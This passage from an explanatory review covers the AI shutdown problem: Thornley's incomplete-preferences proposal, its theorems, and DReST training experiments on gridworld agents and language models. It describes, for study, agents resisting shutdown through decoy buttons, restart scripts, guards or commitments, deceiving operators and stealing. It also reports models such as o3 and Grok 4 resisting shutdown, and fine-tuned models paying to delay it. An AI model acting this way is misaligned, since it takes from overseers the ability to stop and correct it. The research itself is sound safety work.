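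Since a pessimistic agent may never try anything new, this one can hand control to a mentor, which might be a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. With a suitable set of models and enough pessimism, the agent is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Past experience can't rule out a model in which such an event leads to no further reward, so the agent avoids causing one. If nobody had ever taken control of the grid, this agent could consider a model in which doing so reduced its utility to 0, and would then leave the grid alone.

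This protection depends on what the mentor has done before. If the mentor had previously taken control of a grid without disaster, the agent might learn that it could do so too. The agent's design is also an idealisation that would take far too much computation to run.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the learner can apply what it knows to similar situations.

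Löhr and colleagues' 2026 risk-averse system is closer to practical use, but their tests measured losses on the system's own tasks. These results are good evidence that worst-case choice can protect a system from large losses, but not that it would stop the system from taking resources from people to protect itself.

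## How incomplete preferences could stop an agent resisting shutdown

Preferential gaps give little general protection against power-seeking, but a developer might need them only between early and late shutdown. An agent with no preference between the two would have no reason to give up anything to change when it is shut down. Thornley has built a detailed proposal on this idea, in response to a series of theorems about how hard it is to get the same behaviour from an agent with complete preferences.

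### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

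They then studied a small part of this problem, which was to find a suitable utility function for an expected utility maximiser with a shutdown button. The function had to make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. It also had to ensure that any new agents it built would obey shutdown commands, and that the agent otherwise pursued the goals its programmers gave it. They found no function that did all of this.

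The simplest attempt to prevent resistance gives the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Two theorems show that the agent will give something up to prevent the press if $c$ is too low, and to cause it if $c$ is too high. In the second case, the agent might deliberately do something harmful to make its programmers want to switch it off.

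For example, suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running, and interfering with the button reduces this to 9.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press unlikely | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press likely | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward $c$ is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. As this loss approaches zero, only a reward of exactly 10 works. The right reward also depends on the agent's prospects. If a new opportunity raised the utility of running from 10 to 13, an agent with a reward of 10 would give up 1 unit of utility to prevent the press.

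Soares and colleagues concluded that the agent may need to be indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, proposed a correcting term that keeps the agent's utility the same whether or not someone presses it. But Thornley points out that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It has no incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and it will invest in projects it will almost certainly never finish.

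Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button is no better. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover.

### Where completeness enters

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that apply to more kinds of agent. In the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent:

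- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- has transitive preferences;
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers;
- is indifferent to shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between;
- doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

An agent with many preferential gaps would still resist shutdown if it preferred to stay on. For incomplete preferences to prevent this, the agent must have a gap between staying on and being shut down.

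The last assumption looks the easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley thinks they should try this but not rely on it. An agent can keep people from the button with misleading arguments, threats, a decoy button or copies of itself, and training against each method might teach it to avoid only those methods. An aversion that was strong enough in training might also be too weak when the agent found an unusually large opportunity.

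The second theorem, which concerns whether an agent can avoid having a preference about when it shuts down, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an essay by Thornley, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an agent can live a short life, a long life in which it earns $1, or an equally long life in which it earns $2, and it prefers the $2 life to the $1 life. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between two lives only by being exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between the short life and the $1 life, it must prefer the $2 life to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short life and the $2 life, it must prefer the short life to the $1 one. Either way, it has a preference about when it shuts down. An agent with a preferential gap can lack a preference between the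 short life and both of the long ones.

Useful agents have many preferences between lives of the same length, which makes the problem worse. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts rather than fewer. If it can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. With complete preferences, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one shutdown time to the other.

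The third theorem also assumes completeness, and it concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and running tomorrow without discovering anything. It will then give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tonight, because that lets it discover 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could make agents less patient, but that would also make them less useful.

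### Agents that nobody has asked to stop

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, whereas safety depends on what an agent prefers after it has been asked. For example, when his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it.

He therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. A request could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might lead to disaster, especially if people can also express how worried they are. It also makes interfering with the button disobedient, which an agent that respects people's wishes would dislike in itself. Such an agent violates the last assumption on the list.

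One reply is that an agent might not care what people want. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument, because an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it not to.

Asking an agent to stop can make it resist shutdown or accept it, depending on whether it cares about the harm that worries its operators. Take the agent from the start of the coherence argument, which gets 10 for finishing its task and loses 1 by disabling its off switch. Suppose it has a credence of 0.05 that its operators will shut it down. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 9.5 and disabling it has one of 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If the operators then ask it to stop and its credence rises to 0.9, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of only 1, so the agent disables it and the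 request has made it more dangerous. But suppose the request also convinces the agent that finishing the task has a 50% chance of causing a harm to which it assigns a utility of −100. Carrying on would then have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and the agent would shut down.

Because of this objection, we can't conclude from the theorem alone that capable agents will be hard to shut down. The theorem still holds, and it applies to whatever preferences an agent has after a request.

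The experiments Thorstad reviews suggest that current models often change their behaviour when asked. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when the researchers only warned them of a coming shutdown. Asking them to allow it reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to carry out the shutdown. These models were solving maths problems, though, and little was at stake. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that give such requests too little weight or none, so Thorstad's objection mainly affects how often anyone would need the proposal.

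### Preferences only between lives of the same length

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. On Thornley's definition of preference, a POST-agent that could simply pick its trajectory would therefore sometimes pick a short one and sometimes a long one.

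These gaps are much larger than the ice cream eater's, which would close if the mint contained raisins. A POST-agent that likes paperclips has no preference between a short life with a million paperclips and a long life with none. But it can have almost any preferences, including dangerous ones, between lives of the same length.

Thornley calls POST a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human preferences, whereas POST depends only on when the agent shuts down. He therefore expects POST to be easier to train, by rewarding agents for varying the trajectory lengths they choose.

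POST alone doesn't determine how an agent will respond to an attempt to shut it down. Real agents choose between lotteries over lives rather than between lives themselves, so the argument needs further premises to cover those choices.

### From lives to lotteries

In Thornley's terminology, two lotteries have the same length if they give a nonzero probability to exactly the same shutdown times, even if the probabilities are very different. If an agent can be shut down either early or late, allowing shutdown might make the early time 99% likely, and resisting might make it 1% likely. These are still same-length lotteries because both times are possible under both options.

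He wants to show that a POST-agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, and he uses three premises to do so.

The first premise, Negative Dominance, applies to lotteries with no shutdown times in common. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. A POST-agent has no such preference between results of different lengths, so it can't prefer either lottery. Thornley regards this premise as a requirement of competence, but ordinary incomplete preferences can violate it. Suppose an ice cream eater has two utility functions. One scores pistachio at 10 and mint at 0, the other does the reverse, and both score vanilla at 6. The eater has a preferential gap between vanilla and each of the other flavours, but prefers vanilla to a coin toss between pistachio and mint, because the toss scores only 5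 on both functions. This preference isn't obviously incompetent, so it is better to train agents to satisfy Negative Dominance than to expect them to satisfy it just because they are competent.

The second premise, that the agent has no circular preferences, is much less doubtful. The third, Non-Arbitrariness, applies to lotteries that share some shutdown times but not all. If an agent prefers any such lottery to another, it must also have preferences in the clearest cases, where one option leads to a preferred life in most states of the world and to a worse one in none. The table shows why a POST-agent that wants to earn money cannot have these preferences. Its three states are equally likely, and "most" means two of them.

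| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers option A to B in the first two states and has no preference in the third, because the lives there differ in length. The same is true of B and C, C and D, D and E, E and F, and F and A. Non-Arbitrariness would require all six preferences, but they form a cycle, so the agent must have no preferences between lotteries of this kind. If "most" means a larger share of the states, a longer table gives the same result.

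A neural network could easily have a few stray preferences that fit no general pattern, so Non-Arbitrariness is doubtful as a prediction about trained agents. But Thornley says developers can also train agents directly on choices between lotteries, which would make this derivation less important.

Thornley argues that a competent POST-agent would not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because competent agents always choose between same-length lotteries. They never give a shutdown time a probability of exactly zero, since no evidence could then raise it and they would accept absurd bets against it. This is convincing for an ideal reasoner, but a real system might treat a remote possibility as impossible. If it thought that resisting ruled out an early shutdown completely, it would have no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, and it might resist.

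### Refusing to pay for a different shutdown time

The next premise is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop that gives away a scoop and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, so when the server offers to take a dollar to bias the wheel towards a flavour of the customer's choice, the customer refuses.

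More exactly, suppose that two lotteries have parts with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1:

$$X=p_1X_1+\dots+p_nX_n,\qquad Y=q_1Y_1+\dots+q_nY_n.$$

Suppose also that the agent has no preference between any two parts of $X$, that it finds each $X_i$ at least as good as the matching $Y_i$, and that it prefers at least one $X_i$ to its match. The premise then requires the agent to prefer $X$ to $Y$, whatever the probabilities.

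We can divide each lottery by shutdown time, so that $X_1$ is what $X$ leads to if the agent shuts down at the earliest possible time, and so on. The parts of $X$ then have different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them, and the premise applies. The result is Neutrality, meaning that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between shutdown times.

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can let its operators shut it down, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

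| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting makes a late shutdown more likely and the agent makes more paperclips if it runs for longer. A neutral agent gives no weight to that change in likelihood, and allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip than resisting whether shutdown comes early or late. It therefore allows shutdown, even though nobody would want it to have the goal of making paperclips.

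Thorstad compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay $10 to protect their car's windscreen. He replies that these arguments fail because people prefer paying and keeping their windscreen to not paying and losing it. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a long life with two paperclips over a short life with one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its owner may still want it to run for longer, in which case its neutrality is a real drawback.

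The premise against costly shifts matters more than the ice cream example suggests, because an agent can satisfy POST without being neutral. Suppose the paperclip agent has a set of utility functions, one for every positive or negative value of $c$, and each counts paperclips and adds a bonus $c$ for a late shutdown. This agent satisfies POST, since any short life scores higher than any long one on some functions and lower on others. Allowing shutdown now scores $1.2+0.1c$ and resisting scores $1.8+0.9c$. Resisting is better if $c$ is above −0.75 and worse if it is below, so the agent has a gap between the two options and might choose either.

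This agent has incomplete preferences of the standard kind: it prefers one option to another only if every utility function in a set agrees. Such preferences satisfy independence, but a neutral agent's preferences violate it, as Thornley acknowledges. So giving an agent gaps in the right place isn't enough to make it neutral. Developers also have to make it treat those gaps as a reason not to give anything up to influence when it is shut down.

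He argues that ordinary training will encourage this. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot has no preference between two identical cups, but bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand one. The bribe wastes its user's money, so training will discourage it. But the robot is exactly indifferent between identical cups, so the example is weaker evidence about agents with preferential gaps.

### From Neutrality to allowing shutdown

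The argument also assumes a version of maximality in which the agent chooses at random among the permitted options. Its last premise is that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Neutrality then makes the agent prefer allowing shutdown, and maximality ensures that it doesn't resist.

This version of maximality is a modest requirement for an agent that already chooses reliably in line with its preferences. Thornley thinks resisting shutdown almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Developers can also give the agent an aversion to resisting. Even a weak aversion, too inconsistent to keep people safe on its own, would make resistance slightly worse for the agent at every possible shutdown time. The premise that resistance is always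 worse for the agent fails if the agent values resistance for its own sake, or if resisting happens to help with its goals for some shutdown time.

### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user and can either take $1 now or invest to earn $3 later, with a 1% chance of being shut down before the investment pays off. A useful agent should invest, but Neutrality doesn't favour either option, because taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late.

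He therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it ignores how its actions affect the probabilities of different shutdown times. If $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of lottery $X$ given a life of length $l$, an ordinary expected utility maximiser scores $X$ as

$$\sum_l \Pr(l\mid X)\,u_l(X_l),$$

whereas an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ scores it as

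$$\sum_l u_l(X_l).$$

Taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, satisfy a weak form of independence, and meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length. The developers must then decide how much a dollar in a short life counts against a dollar in a long one. To make them count equally, they train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. Each gives an even chance of a short or a long life, but one pays an extra dollar in the short life and the other pays it in the long life. With different weights, the agent would act as if early shutdown were more or less likely, but never as if it could change that likelihood. It can still have accurate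 beliefs about whether it can change the likelihood, as long as it gives those beliefs no weight when it chooses.

The score ranks any two same-length lotteries. If competent agents only choose between same-length lotteries, a POST-agent has complete preferences over all the options it faces in deployment. The gaps in its preferences appear in training, where it chooses between lives of definite and different lengths, and they affect its later behaviour only through the probabilities it ignores. A small-improvement test on a deployed agent would therefore find no gaps. Apart from its neutrality about shutdown, the agent would also pursue paperclips or profits as single-mindedly as any other maximiser.

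A neutral agent may even be more reckless than one that maximises expected value. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 in either case. An agent that maximised the user's expected balance would work, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more both with early shutdown ($2 rather than $1) and without it ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This would let developers correct their mistakes one at a time, provided that no single mistake is disastrous.

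### Where an agent might still resist

An agent might prevent shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent uses no resources to resist shutdown, so Neutrality gives it no reason to build elsewhere. He proposes providing several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

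This works well for a badly placed factory, but less well if the agent's goals lead it to take control of something that every shutdown method depends on, such as a communications network. The agent also still has reason to protect itself from other kinds of interference. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic to avoid being hit by a car. For the same reason, an agent might guard its factory against people who want to dismantle it, and the guards could end up keeping people from the shutdown button. The agent would gain less from guards if people who objected to the factory reliably shut the agent down instead of dismantling the factory.

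Another difficulty is that an agent can learn from how long it survives. Suppose resisting and then surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. In Thornley's example, allowing shutdown would still give 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one, but resisting would give 0 and 10. Resisting is then worse only in the short life, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Neutrality+ with equal weights requires it, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

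He replies that surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue, and he expects agents to be less certain about people than about their own power. He also argues that as agents learn more about both, this kind of evidence will matter less, while the drawback of resisting will remain.

His most interesting reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. Suppose the agent would make 0 paperclips in a short life and 11 in a long one if it made a feeble attempt. It would then prefer the feeble attempt to the serious one, even though the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long life only from 10% to 10.01%. The agent would still resist, but its resistance would almost never work. This holds only if the agent has a feeble option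 and draws the right conclusion from surviving.

A related problem arises when an agent can commit itself in advance. Thornley describes an agent that has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the toss goes one way, the agent will earn nothing more before a late shutdown. If it goes the other way, the agent will probably be shut down early, but will earn another $3 if it survives. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that protects it from early shutdown only in the second case. The robot doesn't change what the agent earns in a short life, but it makes a long life more likely to include the extra $3. This raises average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

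An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ with equal weights won't build the robot if it costs $1, but will at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive, and says a neutral agent won't pay extra to hide them, so people will probably notice. The expense is the more dependable protection, because the cheapest way to make such a commitment may also happen to be hard to notice.

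Finally, a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a capable new agent is to copy oneself, and a copy would be neutral too. Making the copy resist shutdown without damaging its abilities would probably require further training. The agent would then face the problem of getting its creation to do what it wanted, and people could watch for such projects more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

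This is a good reply when the new agent has to be as capable as the old one. But a short program that restarts a process whenever it stops is easy to write, and engineers use such programs to recover from crashes. A neutral agent wouldn't give anything up for one to avoid shutdown, but it might install one to keep its paperclip machines running. An agent whose job was to train other models would also find it much easier to produce a successor that wasn't neutral.

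### The rest of corrigibility

Thornley aims only for shutdownability, which is much narrower than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it. Even if his whole argument succeeds, a neutral agent need not let people modify it while it is running. If programmers changed an agent's goal from paperclips to staples, it would make fewer paperclips however long it ran before shutdown, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to stop them. The programmers would have to shut it down before changing its goal.

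Neutrality also does little to prevent deception. The agent won't spend resources to deceive its operators about when they should shut it down. But if a lie would persuade them to give it more wire, the agent would end up with more paperclips however long it ran before shutdown, and Neutrality wouldn't discourage the lie.

Neutrality makes an agent less likely to repair safety measures. Suppose the shutdown button breaks and the agent could fix it by using up one paperclip. The repair would leave the agent with one fewer paperclip whatever the length of its life, and its only other effect would be to make early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent would therefore leave the button broken, just as it would leave a working one alone. Developers could train the agent to value repairs and honesty when it compares lives of the same length, but they would then be relying on the complicated goals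 that POST was meant to make unnecessary.

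## Experiments in training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley's proposal needs agents that choose at random between shutting down earlier and later, but ordinary training almost never produces them. He and his collaborators designed a reward function that does, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They tested it first on very simple simulated agents and then, in 2026, on neural-network agents and language models.

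### How DReST works

The agent does the same task many times. Each run earns an ordinary reward for how well the agent did, but DReST reduces that reward if the agent has often chosen runs of the same length before. The agent can't remember earlier runs, and every run looks the same to it, so it can't alternate between short and long ones. Like the forgetful agent in the ice cream shop, it does best by choosing between them at random.

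In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea in gridworlds, small boards of squares where an agent moves around collecting coins. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. In an example from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

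In run number $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it chose, so taking the 2 in a short life or the 4 in a long one scores 1 before any discount. In the exponent, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. The fraction $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its runs evenly. Because $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, the reward shrinks if the agent has chosen this length more often than that and grows if it has chosen it less often.

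Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, the agent always collects the best coin it can, and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the value Cullen and colleagues used in gridworlds.

| Choices | Run 1 | Run 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length twice | 1 | $0.9^{0.5}\approx 0.95$ | 1.95 |
| Different lengths | 1 | $0.9^{-0.5}\approx 1.05$ | 2.05 |

If an agent chooses the long life with probability $p$ in each of two runs, it will choose different lengths with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$. At that value its expected total is about 2.00, against 1.95 if it always makes the same choice. The gap grows quickly with more runs. Over 32 runs, the number in each of Cullen and colleagues' series, an agent that always chose the same length would earn about 15.9, while one that chose evenly at random would earn about 32.7.

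Thornley and colleagues proved that, in any series of two or more runs, a policy that maximises this reward chooses evenly between the available lengths and collects as much as possible at each. The formula requires $m$, which nobody will know exactly for most real tasks. They argue that a rough estimate is enough, because the agent will still choose between lengths with some randomness, even if not evenly.

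### Measuring randomness and performance

The researchers use two scores. NEUTRALITY measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. It is the entropy of those choices, a standard measure of randomness:

$$\text{NEUTRALITY}=-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two lengths, an agent's NEUTRALITY score is 0 if it always chooses the same one, 1 if it chooses each half the time, and 0.72 if it splits 80–20. The capitals distinguish this score from the Neutrality condition, which an agent with a perfect score could still violate by giving something up to avoid shutdown.

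USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only what it could have collected in a life of the length it chose. If $C$ is the value of the coins collected,

$$\text{USEFULNESS}=\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{E(C\mid l)}{\max E(C\mid l)}.$$

In the example gridworld, an agent that never presses the button and always takes the coin worth 2 gets a perfect USEFULNESS score of 1, even though it could have taken the coin worth 4.

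### Results in gridworlds

In the first study, Thornley and colleagues used a basic learning algorithm that stores separate action probabilities for each situation the agent can be in. The agents learned to score well on both measures and needed few extra runs to learn to collect coins effectively. But each agent trained in only one gridworld, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one.

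Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

| Algorithm and reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
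| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The ordinary agents settled on one length in each gridworld. The DReST agents' NEUTRALITY scores are roughly what an agent would get by splitting its choices 79–21 in every gridworld.

To the researchers' surprise, the DReST agents also had higher USEFULNESS scores than the ordinary agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, which suggests that they had overfitted. Cullen and colleagues think that choosing at random protected the DReST agents from overfitting, as other methods of adding randomness to training do. The result doesn't show that DReST agents collected more coins overall, because the score doesn't count the coins an agent gave up by choosing a short life.

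The DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents in test USEFULNESS within the first tenth of training, even though they saw fewer different boards in the same time. Each gridworld was repeated 32 times, which could have made training much slower.

### Results in language models

Cullen and colleagues published their first language-model results in April 2026. They later found that the order of the options in the prompts had partly caused some of those results. They reran the experiments with larger models, put the options in random order and had the models reason before answering. The new results, released in October 2026, replace the earlier ones.

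The new experiments used four models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The training set had 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a task and asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and, usually, how good its work would be. In one, the model has to analyse a dataset for an economist. If it shuts down after 50,000 time steps, its analysis can score 5 or 3 out of 10. If it shuts down after 100,000, the analysis can score 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9, and for avoiding the 3 and the 7.

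For comparison, the researchers also gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, with a reward proportional to the task score. They repeated both kinds of training five times per model.

On 500 new prompts about other kinds of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on NEUTRALITY, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers estimated each score from eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90. Every DReST model scored at least 0.99 on USEFULNESS, meaning that it almost never chose the worse piece of work.

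Option order explains little of this randomness. When Cullen and colleagues compared only answers to prompts that listed the options in the same order, NEUTRALITY fell by at most 0.06. Exact indifference can't explain the randomness either, because the scores on offer at the two shutdown times differed from prompt to prompt, and an indifferent model would have favoured one time as soon as they changed. The models' behaviour looks much more like the preferential gap that Thornley wanted.

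### Paying to influence shutdown

His argument requires the models to go further and refuse to use resources to change the probability of being shut down earlier or later. None of the training prompts involved chance, so Cullen and colleagues wrote a separate set of 500 prompts to test this. In one example, a model summarising a legal case can leave its chances of shutdown alone or spend time writing a script that makes late shutdown more likely.

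| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 3 (probability 0.65) | 9 (probability 0.35) | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 (probability 0.25) | 7 (probability 0.75) | 5.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would write the script, but a neutral model would not, because writing it lowers the score by 2 whenever shutdown occurs. Every prompt in the set has this structure.

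The researchers noticed that DReST had its largest effect where influencing shutdown raised the expected score only slightly, so they added a low-gain test of 300 more prompts in which the rise was between 0.25 and 0.6 points. The table shows how often each model gave something up to influence shutdown on both tests, after ordinary fine-tuning and after DReST.

| Model | NEUTRALITY after DReST | Main test: ordinary | Main test: DReST | Low gain: ordinary | Low gain: DReST |
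|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced paying in all four models, by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and 17 to 27 points on the low-gain test. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate on the main test rose from 13% to about 32%, although it had never trained on this kind of choice. Cullen and colleagues take this as support for Thornley's prediction that training an agent to satisfy POST also makes it more likely to satisfy Neutrality.

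But the DReST models still paid to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of their answers on the main test, and Gemma 4 12B paid in 93%. They also paid more often when the expected gain was larger. A neutral agent would refuse whatever the gain, so these models gave weight to the chance of a later shutdown.

The results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that more of the same training might not be enough. Its NEUTRALITY was close to the highest score the test could be expected to give, but it paid in three-quarters of its answers. Granite 4.2 8B had the lowest NEUTRALITY and paid least often. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what we would expect if the problem lay in the step from POST to Neutrality. Like the paperclip agent with a bonus for late shutdown, an agent can lack any preference between definite lives of different lengths and still be willing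 to pay for a better chance of a long one.

Developers could respond by training models directly on gambles over shutdown times and rewarding them for refusing to give anything up to change the odds. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents for Neutrality, though mainly to find out how well such agents perform.

### Neutrality or noise

DReST rewards random choices, so it might have made the models more random in general. A model that nearly always paid would then pay less often without becoming more neutral. Cullen and colleagues checked this with five further sets of 200 prompts. In four of the sets, the models should clearly either take the action that influences shutdown or refuse it. The table shows how often they took it, as a range across the four models.

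| Effect of the action | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the score at one or both shutdown times and lowers neither | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Lowers the score at each time and the expected score | 2–6% | 3–8% |
| Lowers the score and makes early shutdown more likely | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Improves the score and makes early shutdown more likely | 99–100% | 92–98% |

In the fifth set, influencing shutdown cost nothing, so Neutrality didn't favour either answer.

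The DReST models were slightly more erratic, but far less than they would have to be for noise to explain the results. Gemma 4 12B's rate of paying on the low-gain test fell from 90.7% to 73.4%. For random answering alone to cause this drop, the model would have had to answer at random in about 43% of cases. It would then have taken actions that lowered even its expected score about 23% of the time, but it did so only 3% of the time.

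Qwen3-14B provides further evidence because its rate on the low-gain test fell below 50%, and random answers can pull a high rate down towards 50% but not past it. Granite 4.2 8B's rate also fell just below 50%, but its results varied more between training runs. Some of Granite's answers ran past the length limit before reaching a decision, so its figures exclude them.

The researchers also tried making the untrained Qwen3-14B more random by raising its sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely. At a temperature of 1.6, its rates of influencing shutdown changed by at most about two percentage points. At 2.0, more than a third of its answers were unreadable. This comparison is weaker than the others because no temperature made the model choose between shutdown times as randomly as DReST did.

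### The cost of not extending useful work

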